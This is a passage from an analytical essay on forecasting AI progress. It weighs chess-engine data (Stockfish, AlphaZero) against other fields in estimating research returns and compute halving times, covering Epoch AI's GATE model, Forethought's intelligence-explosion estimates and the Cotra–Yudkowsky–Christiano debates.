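The table shows why a forecaster might prefer to carry over r. SAT solving improved much more slowly than image recognition but has higher estimated returns, because far fewer new people joined the field. The figures imply that the number of authors grew nearly eight times as fast in image recognition. The halving times differ by a factor of about eight, and the median values of r, with Stockfish included, by about four.

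But the ranges are so wide that the fields could have the same returns or very different ones. Three of the four ranges include values above and below 1. The exception is SAT solving, which has the least direct estimate of its rate of improvement. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate from another group's claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years.

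The results also depend on which authors count as working in a field. Erdil and colleagues couldn't test their choices, because a single observation leaves no other data to check a model against. They presented the four estimates as tentative and as a demonstration of how to work with scarce data.

Even so, the estimates partly answer Christiano's question of whether doubling research effort typically doubles performance or whether such returns are rare. The best guess for these five kinds of software is that doubling effort roughly doubles performance or more than doubles it. Erdil and colleagues put r for the American economy at only about 0.25, so doubling research effort there raises productivity by less than a fifth. Returns to research do seem unusually high in software, though chess has the lowest estimate of the five. Epoch AI concluded that returns above 1 in software looked very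 plausible, but that the chess result by itself was weak evidence against accelerating progress, if AI research resembles work on chess programs.

### Where the chess figure enters forecasts

The chess estimate has a direct role in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. In the model, investment in chips and in hardware and software research lets AI do more of the work, and the resulting growth funds more investment. Software efficiency follows a version of the Jones equation, so the model needs values for λ and β.

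They took λ, about 0.4, from Stockfish, explaining that chess had by far the best data. For r they used 1.25, a round figure for the returns Erdil and colleagues had found across several fields, including image recognition and chess. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives a β of 0.32. If they had also used the chess figure for r, β would have been 0.48, and the difficulty of improving software would have risen about 50% faster with each gain.

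Because the model measures research effort in dollars, the modellers multiplied λ by 0.35 to get 0.14. They assumed that doubling research spending much less than doubles the amount of labour, since good researchers are scarce. With β at 0.32, each doubling of spending then yields only about 0.44 doublings of efficiency in the long run. That is far below 1.25, and most of the reduction comes from the assumption about money and labour, which has nothing to do with chess.

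*GATE* also uses the chess value of λ for research on computer chips, assuming that extra researchers get in each other's way to the same degree in both kinds of work. Its forecast of chip prices therefore relies on tests of a chess program. Chess affects how the model's rate of software progress responds to more spending and to past progress, but the starting rate, 70 percent a year, is not the chess rate.

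The modellers describe the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but the original estimate used the number of completed tests, which measures the work of computers at least as much as the work of people. The number of tests could stand in for human labour only if it had grown in proportion to the number of people working on Stockfish, and the estimate does not show that it did.

Eth and Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, set aside their chess figure of 0.8. They consider it and their figures for Atari, SAT solving and linear programming less relevant to frontier AI than the one for image recognition. They then raise their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 to allow for gains that efficiency measurements miss, such as new capabilities and better ways of using a trained system. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply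 of chips.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns this into a calculation, again starting from the 1.4 for image recognition:

| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes systems more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
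| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger machines (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The median result is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

Repeating the calculation with the chess figure, 0.825, gives about 0.7. If the range is as wide in proportion, the chance of acceleration falls to about one in three. So using chess instead of image recognition is enough to change the central forecast from progress that speeds up to progress that slows down.

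However, the factor of 9/16 may not apply to chess. It comes from two measurements of image recognition, one of which held performance fixed and found slower progress, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for the Stockfish estimate. Without this factor, the chess figure leads to about 1.25 and the two starting points agree. The agreement is partly luck, but it shows that the adjustments matter as much as the starting figure, and several of them are guesses, as the paper states.

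Epoch AI and Forethought disagree about what makes evidence good. Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish because its record has hundreds of data points, enough to test whether research effort has any effect. Forethought calls image recognition the best-quality data on the question, although the estimate of r from that data rests on one average rate and a count of authors. The stronger argument for using it is that image-recognition programs are neural networks, which developers train much as they train frontier systems. A forecaster could reasonably use both, and would get an r close to 1 with wide uncertainty in both directions.

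### Does the number of tests measure research effort?

The most serious doubts about the Stockfish estimate, several of which Erdil and colleagues raise, concern its measure of effort. It isn't clear whether the effort behind a chess program includes only the people working on leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The first group can grow much faster when a field is new, because it starts from a small base. The count of tests also leaves out research done elsewhere, such as the decades of work on neural networks that Stockfish drew on when it adopted one in 2020.

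The estimate of r is probably too high if the missing inputs grew faster than the number of tests, because it then understates how fast research effort grew, and probably too low if they grew more slowly. Christiano raised a related concern when he asked that his chess matches exclude knowledge that programs had gained by running on large computers, since including it could greatly overstate the returns to human research. Stockfish's neural network is knowledge of that kind, because it learned from positions that computers had evaluated.

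The main defence of using the number of tests to measure effort is statistical evidence that it helps to predict Stockfish's progress. The measure may be crude, but researchers who estimate returns in other fields usually can't show even that much. The count is therefore probably relevant, though it may be incomplete. Pooling the estimate with those from the other four fields also helps a little, because they use a different measure of effort with different faults, and it would be surprising if every fault pushed in the same direction.

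Causation could also run the other way. Contributors may run more tests when a new idea looks promising, so that progress attracts effort as well as resulting from it. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but didn't find it, and they thought the resulting bias could go in either direction.

Another objection applies only to the scenario in which AI does the research. Fishtest can run more tests when contributors supply more machines, but in the feedback loop the supply of machines is fixed and only the amount of thinking grows. Epoch AI acknowledges that its simple model treats thinking as the only input, and so overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments also matter and don't come to need much less compute.

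Forethought assumes that thinking and experiments contribute equally to software progress. If the number of Fishtest tests is a proxy for the two combined, and only thinking can grow, the return on thinking alone is half of 0.825, or about 0.41. Each doubling of efficiency would then take noticeably longer than the last, and chess would be fairly strong evidence against acceleration.

Eth and Davidson reply that a fixed set of chips can run more experiments as software becomes more efficient. They add that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its language model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also argue that AI systems with plenty of time to think could design experiments better, catch errors before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear.

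The first reply is partly right for chess. A program that is twice as efficient can play a game of the same quality in half the time, so the same machines could complete twice as many tests. But they complete more tests only if developers shorten the games. If developers keep the time per move fixed, to find changes that work at the highest level of play, the program plays better but the number of tests stays the same.

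The second reply depends on whether results from small experiments hold at full size. Chess is a favourable case because games are easy to repeat and always end with a clear result. Epoch AI raises a broader worry, which no single estimate can resolve, that software progress may depend on hardware progress. The two have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because faster machines let researchers try ideas they couldn't before. The Stockfish record covers eleven years in which the number of tests kept growing, so it can't show how much progress there would have been if the machines had stopped improving.

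## The case that games overstate progress

The features that make chess well documented may also make chess AI improve unusually fast. Cotra raised this worry about narrow benchmarks in general, and so assumed slower algorithmic progress in her biological anchors forecast than the records suggested.

### How Cotra chose her rate

One of Cotra's sources was Hernandez and Brown, who trained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best of the later networks needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Her other source was Grace's study of six fields, including game playing. Cotra did not examine it in detail, because most of it predates the boom in neural networks and its results are hard to convert into compute at a fixed level of performance. Christiano, who advised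 her on the project, read the study as implying a halving every 13 to 36 months.

She then settled on two to three years. In her explanation, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, she gives several reasons why the measured rates might be too fast for transformative AI. Both sources cover narrow problems with simple benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimize directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. If the compute needed to train one is falling, it must be falling through progress on proxies. For example, a design that reduces the compute needed to train image classifiers or language models might also help with a transformative model. Such a model might also need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

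If each halving of the compute needed on the benchmark produces only a fraction s of a halving for the transformative model, the halving time for that model is 16 months divided by s. Cotra's halving time of two to three years corresponds to an s of between 0.67 and 0.44, so she was in effect assuming that about half to two-thirds of benchmark progress carries over. She didn't derive the figure this way but described it as a judgement, and she expected some readers to adjust the rate in the opposite direction. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input to her forecast.

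Suppose training compute is split evenly between two independent problems, vision and language, and that the compute needed for vision halves every year while the compute needed for language halves every four years. Over the first four years the total halves about every 26 months. Over the next four it halves only about every 42 months, because nearly all the remaining compute goes to language. In the long run, the total falls at about the rate of the slowest-improving part. This matters less if the parts share their methods, and to a large extent they now do, since transformers handle both text and images.

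Suppose the compute required is a million times what a developer can afford, and affordable compute grows 1.87-fold a year. The gap closes in 12 years if the compute required halves every 16 months, and in 14 to 16 years under her adjusted halving time of two to three years. If affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year, her adjustment delays the date by only about a year. So the argument could be entirely right and still change the forecast less than many of the other inputs, although the slower halving time has since proved too slow for language models.

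The older game records may not need the adjustment. Grace's estimates for chess and Go convert to halving times of 24 to 37 months, about what Cotra chose after slowing the rate down. Cotra's argument casts doubt on the faster records, such as Stockfish's halving time of 15 to 19 months and the four-month halving time from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero.

### Which fields get noticed

Grace advised treating many of her figures as optimistic, partly because she was concerned that developers improve whatever they can measure. For example, a speech recognition program's accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works, so accuracy is likely to improve faster, even if users care more about range.

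Grace's other concern was selection bias. A field with dramatic progress gets written about, in some cases by people who want to show how fast it is moving. She recommended giving more weight to competitions than to surveys of past progress, and more weight to problems singled out early than to those picked after progress had happened. She acknowledged that the bias could run the other way, since unusually slow fields may attract attention too.

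Her data contain some evidence of the effect. In competitions for SAT solvers, performance rose by 5 to 15 percent a year. If those figures measure speed, it would double every five to fourteen years. Surveys that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which solves planning problems where certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year, but Grace noted that the field had attracted attention because of those gains.

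By her criteria, chess is one of the better cases. Researchers chose it in the 1950s, before anyone knew how fast programs would improve, and the rating lists include weak programs as well as strong ones. Go is similar, though its records are patchier. Selection probably explains little of the long-run rate of improvement in either game. It is a much bigger problem for the comparisons of AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero and of OpenAI Five with Rerun, which Hernandez and Brown made after the improvements had occurred. Developers' habit of working towards the score remains a concern in all these cases.

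### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero's training in chess illustrates what a game provides. The program starts out knowing only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win.

The program plays against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search of about 800 continuations on its internal board, and the search usually favours better moves than the network would have picked alone. The rules determine whether the finished game is a win, a loss or a draw. Training then adjusts the network so that its predictions of the winner come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices. The improved network guides better searches in the next games.

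In a 2018 paper, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaZero's full chess training run took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero played about 1,400 games and updated its network more than 20 times every second. It used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to play the games and overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

### What each feature is worth

If chess had no rule for deciding who had won, a strong player would have to judge each final position. At one minute a game, judging 44 million games would take 730,000 hours, or about 370 years of full-time work. The judge would also make mistakes. Random mistakes would average out over more games. If the judge were wrong 10 percent of the time, training would need roughly 1.6 times as many games to get the same information. Consistent mistakes are worse because more games would not correct them. If the judge always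 overrated attacking play, the program would learn to attack too much.

Cotra describes a way to reduce the labour of scoring attempts. People score a sample, and a second network trained to predict their scores can then judge millions more. This works best when judging a task is much easier to learn than doing it, but the second network reproduces any consistent mistakes in the human scores.

Without a simulator, AlphaZero would have to play every game on a real board at normal speed, even if it still had a win signal. At an hour a game, 44 million games would take about 5,000 years on one board. They would take a year on 5,000 boards running day and night, compared with nine hours in the simulator. AlphaZero would also lose its search, because it could no longer try out hundreds of continuations before each move. It could instead learn a model of the game to search with, as DeepMind's later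 program MuZero does, but it would have to learn that model from games on real boards.

Without self-play, AlphaZero would need other opponents for its 44 million games. If people played them and each game took half an hour, that would be 11,000 years of full-time work. Existing chess programs would be more practical, but a fixed opponent is useful only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. When each side is equally likely to win, the result provides one bit of information. When one side wins 99 percent of the time, it provides about 0.08 bits, so a program that always loses or always wins learns little from the results. In self-play the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so most games are close.

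These requirements take human work and waiting time, which a compute forecast does not include. In an interview on an AI safety podcast (Filan 2021), Cotra gave this as a reason transformative AI could arrive later than her model suggested. Developers might be able to afford the compute and know how to train the system, but still lack the data and environments to train it.

### Planning a laboratory experiment

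An open-ended task has none of these features. For example, an AI system learning to plan experiments might propose a test of whether a compound slows the growth of a certain type of cancer cell. Somebody then has to grow the cells, treat them and measure the result. As an illustration, this might take two weeks and cost $2,000 in materials and a technician's time, though many experiments cost far more.

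Running 44 million of these experiments would cost $88 billion. Ten thousand laboratories working in parallel, each completing 26 a year, would need about 170 years. Nobody would train a system this way, and a system that had first learned from published papers would presumably need far fewer experiments. But even a thousandth as many would cost $88 million and take 100 laboratories 17 years.

Each experiment would also teach the system less than a game of chess does. A well-planned experiment may usefully show that a compound doesn't work, which might look like a failure, while a careless one may produce an exciting finding that nobody can repeat. Whether the plan was good is a matter of judgement and may take years to become clear. The system would have no opponent to learn from either, and a program that simulated living cells accurately enough to replace the laboratory would itself be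 a major scientific achievement.

Developers can get around some of this. An experienced scientist could cut the delay from weeks to minutes by approving or rejecting a plan before anyone carries it out. Cotra compares this to adults praising children for doing homework, whose benefits arrive much later. The system could also imitate the plans of good scientists. Both approaches teach it what scientists think a good plan looks like, which may be enough for routine work but is less obviously enough for research that would change the world. Developers now train language models in ways that resemble game training, though mostly on tasks whose results a program can check.

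### A head start is different from a faster rate

All of this shows that a system can learn chess with much less compute, time and money than it would need to learn to plan experiments. A forecast needs something else from the record of games, namely how fast the compute requirement falls. If C₀ is the compute a task requires today and h is its halving time, then after t years it requires:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

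Games could have a lower C₀, a shorter h, or both. If only C₀ differs, a forecaster can use h from games without error, provided the forecast already includes the other task's higher requirement.

In Cotra's method, much of the difference in compute between tasks comes from the effective horizon, which is longer when feedback is slow. Her formula makes compute proportional to that horizon. She estimated the compute needed to train a modest neural network to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, the training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumed. With a horizon of one second, the same formula would give about $56,000. This 3,600-fold difference equals nearly 12 halvings of the compute required, or about 16 years of progress at one halving every 16 months. But if both tasks improve at that rate, the slow-feedback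 task stays about 16 years behind.

A forecaster who has already assumed a long horizon because real work gives slow feedback would be double counting if they also lengthened the halving time just because games give quick feedback. Cotra mostly avoids this problem because her stated reasons for lengthening the halving time concern what researchers can aim at.

### Does quick feedback also speed up research?

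There is a good argument that games overstate progress, because researchers need feedback just as the systems they train do, and games provide it quickly. Suppose a developer has a change that would raise a chess program's score against its previous version from 50 to 51 percent, a gain of about 7 Elo. The developer would need about 10,000 games to distinguish that gain from luck with reasonable confidence. AlphaZero's training hardware played that many in seven seconds, and if test games ran a thousand times slower, they would take two hours.

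Suppose another developer has a change that would raise the share of successful experiments from 50 to 51 percent. The statistics are the same, so the test needs about 10,000 experiments. At $2,000 each, they would cost $20 million, and 100 laboratories would take nearly four years to run them. Nobody will run that test, so the developer will either pursue only changes big enough to show up in a few dozen experiments or use a cheaper substitute, such as asking scientists to rate the plans.

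This provides a mechanism for Cotra's point about proxies. Much of the progress in chess came from many small improvements, and a field can accumulate those only if it can tell which ones are real. Where a direct test is too expensive, small gains go unnoticed, or researchers select for gains on the proxy that don't carry over. Either would slow yearly efficiency gains as well as raise the initial compute requirement. Developers can also exploit the quirks of a known target. Stockfish's neural network is fast because it exploits the fact that a chess move changes only a few squares, which is of little use to a system that plans experiments.

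Games may overstate progress because quick testing lets researchers find the good ideas sooner, and the ones that remain are harder to find. In the Jones equation, which Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish, the most natural way to represent quicker testing is a larger θ, the constant that sets how much progress a given research effort produces. But θ has no effect on the long-run growth rate of efficiency, which equals r times the growth rate of research effort. If θ doubles, efficiency grows faster for a time, then returns to its old growth rate at a permanently higher level, by a factor of about 4.3 with the Stockfish value of β. On this account, quick feedback speeds up efficiency growth in games only temporarily.

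The temporary effect could last for years, though. With the Stockfish exponents and research effort growing 23 percent a year, a field that begins at twice its long-run growth rate would still be growing about 50 percent faster than that rate after five years and about 25 percent faster after ten. Growth could therefore have been above its long-run rate throughout a record as short as Stockfish's. The conclusion also depends on quick feedback changing only θ. If researchers who can't test their ideas properly gain less from having more colleagues, λ would be lower in open-ended fields, and so would the long-run rate. Nobody has measured whether they do gain less.

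A field's remaining room for improvement seems to matter at least as much as how easily researchers can test ideas. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Go programs could improve so much because there had been extremely little investment in them. This explanation for fast progress doesn't depend on clear rules or self-play. It would apply equally to an open-ended skill that few people had tried to train efficiently, and it would stop applying to Go once investment increased.

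Cotra's assumptions reflect a similar idea, with halving times that vary by horizon and compute requirement. For a short horizon and a requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, she assumed that the requirement halved every three years and could fall about a hundredfold in total. For a long horizon and about 10³⁸ FLOP, she assumed that it halved every two years and could fall ten-thousandfold. She gave the faster rate to the versions of transformative AI with the slowest feedback because they had more room to improve.

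The measurements don't suggest that a clear measure of success is enough to produce fast progress. Every chess and Go game has an undisputed result, but the compute that programs needed during play halved more slowly up to 2013 than the compute needed to train image recognition models did in the years that followed. Linear programming has exact answers and improved more slowly still, with a halving time of about six years. Differences in research effort and in the kind of compute measured could account for much of this. The comparison can't be extended to open-ended work, because every field with a known halving time has some automatic score, which researchers need to hold performance fixed while they measure the fall in compute.

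## The case that games understate progress or say little about it

Forecasters like chess because it has a long, steady record of ratings, but a problem that a single paper suddenly solves has no such record. Forecasters who learn only from problems that improved gradually will expect gradual improvement everywhere, and their dates for transformative AI could be too late.

### Does a long record select for steady progress?

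A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suspected that chess appealed to researchers because its progress had been so steady. The commenter thought that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress, since computers now do some things fairly efficiently that they couldn't do at all a few years ago. Chess programs had improved for decades through narrow tricks, such as compact ways of storing a position in memory, better rules for scoring it, and tables of openings and endgames. Choosing chess for its steady progress therefore excludes fields in which a single idea produced most of the improvement.

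Fields differ in how much of their progress comes from software rather than hardware, so using chess to forecast transformative AI requires some reason to think the two are alike in this respect. Chess progress being easy to measure isn't such a reason, and without one the commenter considered the chess results "likely useless."

Suppose that nine fields in ten improve a hundredfold over some period, while the tenth improves by twenty orders of magnitude, the size of leap the commenter had in mind. A forecaster who studied only the nine would predict a hundredfold gain for the tenth and be wrong by eighteen orders of magnitude, compared with six for the million-fold gap in the earlier example. The chess record might likewise describe the usual outcome well without showing how often much larger gains occur.

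Progress in chess AI does seem to have been as smooth as the commenter believed. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish association's ratings show no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The 2008 jump was equal to four years. The series ends before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, but that change added only a year or two of progress.

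Christiano replied that, in the other fields, he knew of very few problems anyone cared about where one paper had cut the compute needed by an enormous factor. In the cases he knew, researchers had found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. This is plausible, because big ideas are easiest to find when few people have looked for them. If it is generally true, a field as well funded as AI should improve more like chess than like a neglected problem.

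Progress in image recognition also supports the commenter's view that machine learning, like chess, advances through little tricks. Hernandez and Brown traced the 44-fold fall in training compute to several changes of modest size. Sparser connections inside the network cut compute at least 4.3-fold, choosing a suitable network size about twofold, and an automated search for better designs 1.8-fold. They considered these techniques relatively independent of the task, whereas most of the tricks in the commenter's list work only for chess. But forecasters need only the rate at which people find tricks, not the tricks themselves, and nobody has shown that people find general tricks faster or slower than specialised ones.

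Christiano accepted part of the objection, agreeing that people tend to choose board games because there is an obvious simple way to start, so progress on them begins early. He thought this made chess similar to SAT solving and factoring and slightly different from image recognition, where progress is hard to measure before the 1990s. He thought chess differed from SAT solving mostly because people find it more interesting and have worked on it for longer, which makes the data cleaner but doesn't make chess a worse analogy. He also said he would like to study fields with huge breakthroughs.

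He asked the commenter whether the objection predicted that chess would behave differently from SAT solving and factoring, that all three would behave alike but differently from image recognition, or that chess changed once programs began to learn. The existing estimates are mixed. Stockfish's halving time falls between those of image recognition and linear programming, so progress in chess is not unusually slow. But chess has the lowest estimated returns to research of the five kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues examined, as the commenter might expect. Their different measure of effort for chess could explain the gap.

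### Gains that come before a skill exists

Researchers normally measure a halving time for a fixed level of performance from the first system that reached it. For image recognition that was AlexNet, and in the Go comparison it was AlphaGo Zero, which was already far stronger than any human player. The measurement leaves out the discoveries that made those systems possible.

Hernandez and Brown thought this omission was probably larger than the gains they had measured. They suggested that simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's early program for learning Atari games, to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Savings like this aren't observed because nobody trains the less efficient system.

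Chess had a leap like this early on. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every line eight moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, has to score 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning skips any continuation that can't affect the choice of move. In the best case, where the program always examines the strongest moves first, it picks the same move after scoring only about 3 million positions. That is a 750,000-fold reduction, or nearly twenty halvings. Chess programmers were using the method by the 1960s, so the four decades of ratings behind Grace's estimate don't include this gain.

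Measured from brute force, the earliest starting point for any skill, the total efficiency gain is astronomically large. Hernandez and Brown took this as some support for the idea that the compute needed for a skill often falls faster before the skill first appears than afterwards. Transformative AI has not appeared yet, so a forecaster needs the rate from before, but the training-compute records in games cover only the period after.

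The correction could be large, though its size is a guess. Hernandez and Brown used a 25-fold gain in image recognition for 2012 to 2018, or one halving every 15.5 months, and suggested that new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100-fold or more. If a further 100-fold gain were counted over the same six years, the total would be 2,500-fold and the halving time 6.4 months. The million-fold gap described earlier would then close in 5.3 years instead of 7.6, assuming affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

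One reason to be careful with these numbers is that nobody has trained a giant DQN on Go. DQN is also an odd baseline, because the best Go programs of 2013 already chose moves by simulating many games. Giving those programs more compute would be a fairer test of how much compute AlphaGo's design saved. Hernandez and Brown themselves warned that such comparisons can produce an astronomical number without much meaning. They recommended plotting performance against training compute for each method to show the whole relationship instead of one point.

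A leap at the moment of arrival also lowers the requirement only once. At a 16-month halving time, a thousandfold leap is worth 3.8 years in the formula, however long the forecast runs. Leaps justify a shorter halving time only if they keep happening.

The omission is also smaller for Stockfish than for Go or image recognition. Erdil and colleagues converted each rating gain, including gains at strengths no program had reached before, into the speed-up an older version would have needed to match it. Their curve therefore accounts for the compute needed to reach new levels of play, provided the conversion formula holds at those levels.

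Still, the argument has held up for AI in general. Astral Codex Ten reports that later research found much slower measured progress on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, than at the frontier. Christiano's claim that breakthroughs come before a problem matters supports the opposite conclusion. Transformative AI is hard to fit to either argument, because developers are investing heavily in a skill that no system has yet shown. AlphaGo is perhaps the closest precedent in games, since a wealthy company pursued professional-level Go before any program had reached it, and succeeded with a new combination of methods.

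### Changes of method

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more radical objection in a 2021 essay criticising Cotra's report. He expected somebody to find a new way of building AI, and thought that no yearly reduction in compute could represent such a change. Astral Codex Ten explains his view by comparing AI to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. An engineer in 1900 who extrapolated the falling cost of balloons would have learned nothing about when aeroplanes would arrive.

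Yudkowsky applied Cotra's approach to Go. If the compute requirement halves three or four times in a decade, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the compute that AlphaGo used ten years later. But in 2006 researchers had barely begun to publish ways of training networks with many layers, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no one could have built such a program then.

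His example raises a problem with the definition of efficiency. The saving from a new method at performance level p is:

E(p) = C_old(p) / C_new(p)

where each C is the compute that method needs to reach p. Suppose the old method improves with more compute up to some level and then flattens out. Above that level C_old(p) is infinite, and so is the saving. K, the gap between today's budget and the compute required with today's methods, is then infinite as well, and the forecasting formula gives no date. Cotra's approach works only if the methods of 2020, with enough compute, could in principle produce transformative AI.

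Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, wrote the most popular reply on LessWrong. Alexander's 2022 post describes him as dividing progress into better hardware, software that follows from better hardware, and software that would have improved anyway, with most progress coming from the first two. On this view, new methods tend to arrive when machines become fast enough to run and test them. Deep networks for Go would have been of little use on 2006 computers, even if somebody had designed them. Compute would then predict progress fairly well even though it isn't the only cause.

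Another commenter explained how the overall trend could stay smooth even though individual methods stop improving. Each method benefits from more compute only within a certain range. Within the old method's range, the new method performs about as well as the old one, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one levels off. If researchers reliably find a successor around the time that available compute exceeds the current method's range, performance will keep rising with compute as before.

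A sceptic in the same discussion asked why one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms, and what "the compute needed with 2020 methods" could mean if those methods would never produce transformative AI. Nobody gave a theoretical answer. The argument for a smooth relationship is that it has held so far, so the years since 2020 are a useful test.

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander found that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. He identified two trends that had sped up. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra's forecast already took into account. The length of task that AI systems can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use much more compute on each answer. Game programs had always worked this way, searching before every move. Alexander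 didn't think the 2024 change was big enough to count as such a shift, and it affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring.

Six years without a change of paradigm are only modest evidence that such changes are rare. A gap that long had about a 30 percent chance if paradigms change every five years on average, and an 89 percent chance if they change every fifty. The gap therefore makes the five-year view somewhat less plausible and gives someone who held the fifty-year view little reason to change their mind.

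Yudkowsky's conclusion that transformative AI would come early also didn't depend on a new paradigm. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, if current methods would take until the 2050s, people looking hard for better ones would probably find them sooner. Alexander judged this reasoning basically right, although the speedup came from current methods. On this argument, the forecast date is the year the compute becomes affordable or the year somebody finds a new method, whichever comes first.

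The possibility of a paradigm shift shortens long forecasts more than short ones. Suppose paradigm shifts arrive at random, once every fifty years on average. If the compute gap takes thirty years to close, as Cotra's central estimate implied in 2020, there is a 45 percent chance that a new paradigm comes first. If it takes 7.5 years, as Stockfish's halving time and recent growth in budgets imply, the chance is 14 percent. The objection therefore weakens the slow forecasts of 2020 more than current ones.

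Forecasters generally model paradigm shifts separately from the halving time of compute requirements. Cotra distinguished steady progress from a "breakthrough" that would take training a transformative model from impossible to broadly feasible. Forethought estimated that for AI systems to make thirty years of progress in one year, efficiency gains alone would have to reach about thirty orders of magnitude. It therefore considered a major paradigm shift the likelier route, though still an unlikely one. Chess data can help modellers estimate the halving time but not the probability of a shift, which they have to guess.

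### Selection for speed and selection for steadiness

Grace's warning that fast-moving fields attract attention implies that published rates of progress are too high, while the objection to Christiano's choice of chess implies that they miss the biggest gains. Both can be true. Fast progress gets a field into the literature, which mainly inflates the average published rate. A field's measure of performance stays usable for decades when there are no sudden leaps, so relying on long records mainly hides the rare extreme cases.

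The two effects also apply unequally to the game records. Selection for speed probably matters little for chess and much more for the comparison of AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero. Selection for steadiness is the bigger worry for chess. In 2021 Christiano chose chess from all the problems that researchers had taken up early, partly because its record was so consistent, and the commenter attacked that choice. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the problems with high investment might tend to be those where researchers are making progress.

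A fair test would require choosing the problems before looking at their histories, for example by taking every problem in a 1980 algorithms textbook and estimating how much the compute needed for each has fallen since. Grace's concern would be justified if the typical problem improved more slowly than the published examples, and the commenter's would be justified if a noticeable share of the problems improved by many orders of magnitude in a single step. The same list could be used to test Christiano's reply, by checking whether the leaps happened before or after people began spending serious money on the problem.

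The test would have to include problems that computers couldn't solve at all in 1980, or it would repeat the omission that worried Hernandez and Brown. Researchers would need to run the old methods on these problems with far more compute than anyone used at the time and see whether they eventually succeed or stop improving. Chess and Go are good places to start because old programs still run and can play each other.

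## How far the measured rate depends on playing strength and hardware

In 2021 Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment matching old chess programs against new ones at different amounts of compute. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he pointed out that the rate of software progress depends on the level of play used to measure it, because programmers write for the machines of their day.

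He therefore divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Better software helps at any speed, while adapted software helps only on a machine that is fast or large enough. For example, modern programs keep a huge table of positions they have already examined, which would not have fitted in the memory of a typical 1990s computer. Public records make it fairly easy to separate the gains from faster machines from those from software as a whole, but they don't show how much of the software gain comes from adaptation.

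### Two matches between an old program and a new one

Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In a scale-down match, the old program plays on the hardware of its own time, and the new program gets less and less compute until the two are even. In a scale-up match, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the old program gets more and more compute until it catches up. Both matches measure how many times more compute the old program needs to equal the new one, but the first measures this at the old level of strength and the second at the new level.

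The scale-down match measures how much the software has improved at the job the old program was written for. It may understate progress, because hardly anyone still writes chess programs for slow machines. The scale-up match measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to faster machines. Christiano expected most published rates to fall between the two.

Alpha-beta pruning illustrates why the two matches can differ so much. At best, it cuts the compute for a search eight moves deep by a factor of 750,000, but for a search four moves deep by a factor of only about 600. An estimate of how much compute pruning saves would therefore depend on how deep the programs could search.

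Christiano wanted the new program to use no knowledge that large computers had produced and no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to check the results against a third program, since one program may do unusually well or badly against another.

### What the chess matches found

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run an experiment much like the scale-down match (*Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke, 2020). He limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with no neural network, could examine, and found its rating at each speed from about 10,000 games against slower copies of the program and older programs. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware and still about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop computer. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 when he lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with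 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary processor from 1994.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the previous year's test using published measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on the hardware of the time from 1994 to 1997. Actual desktop programs reached that level around 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of faster hardware.

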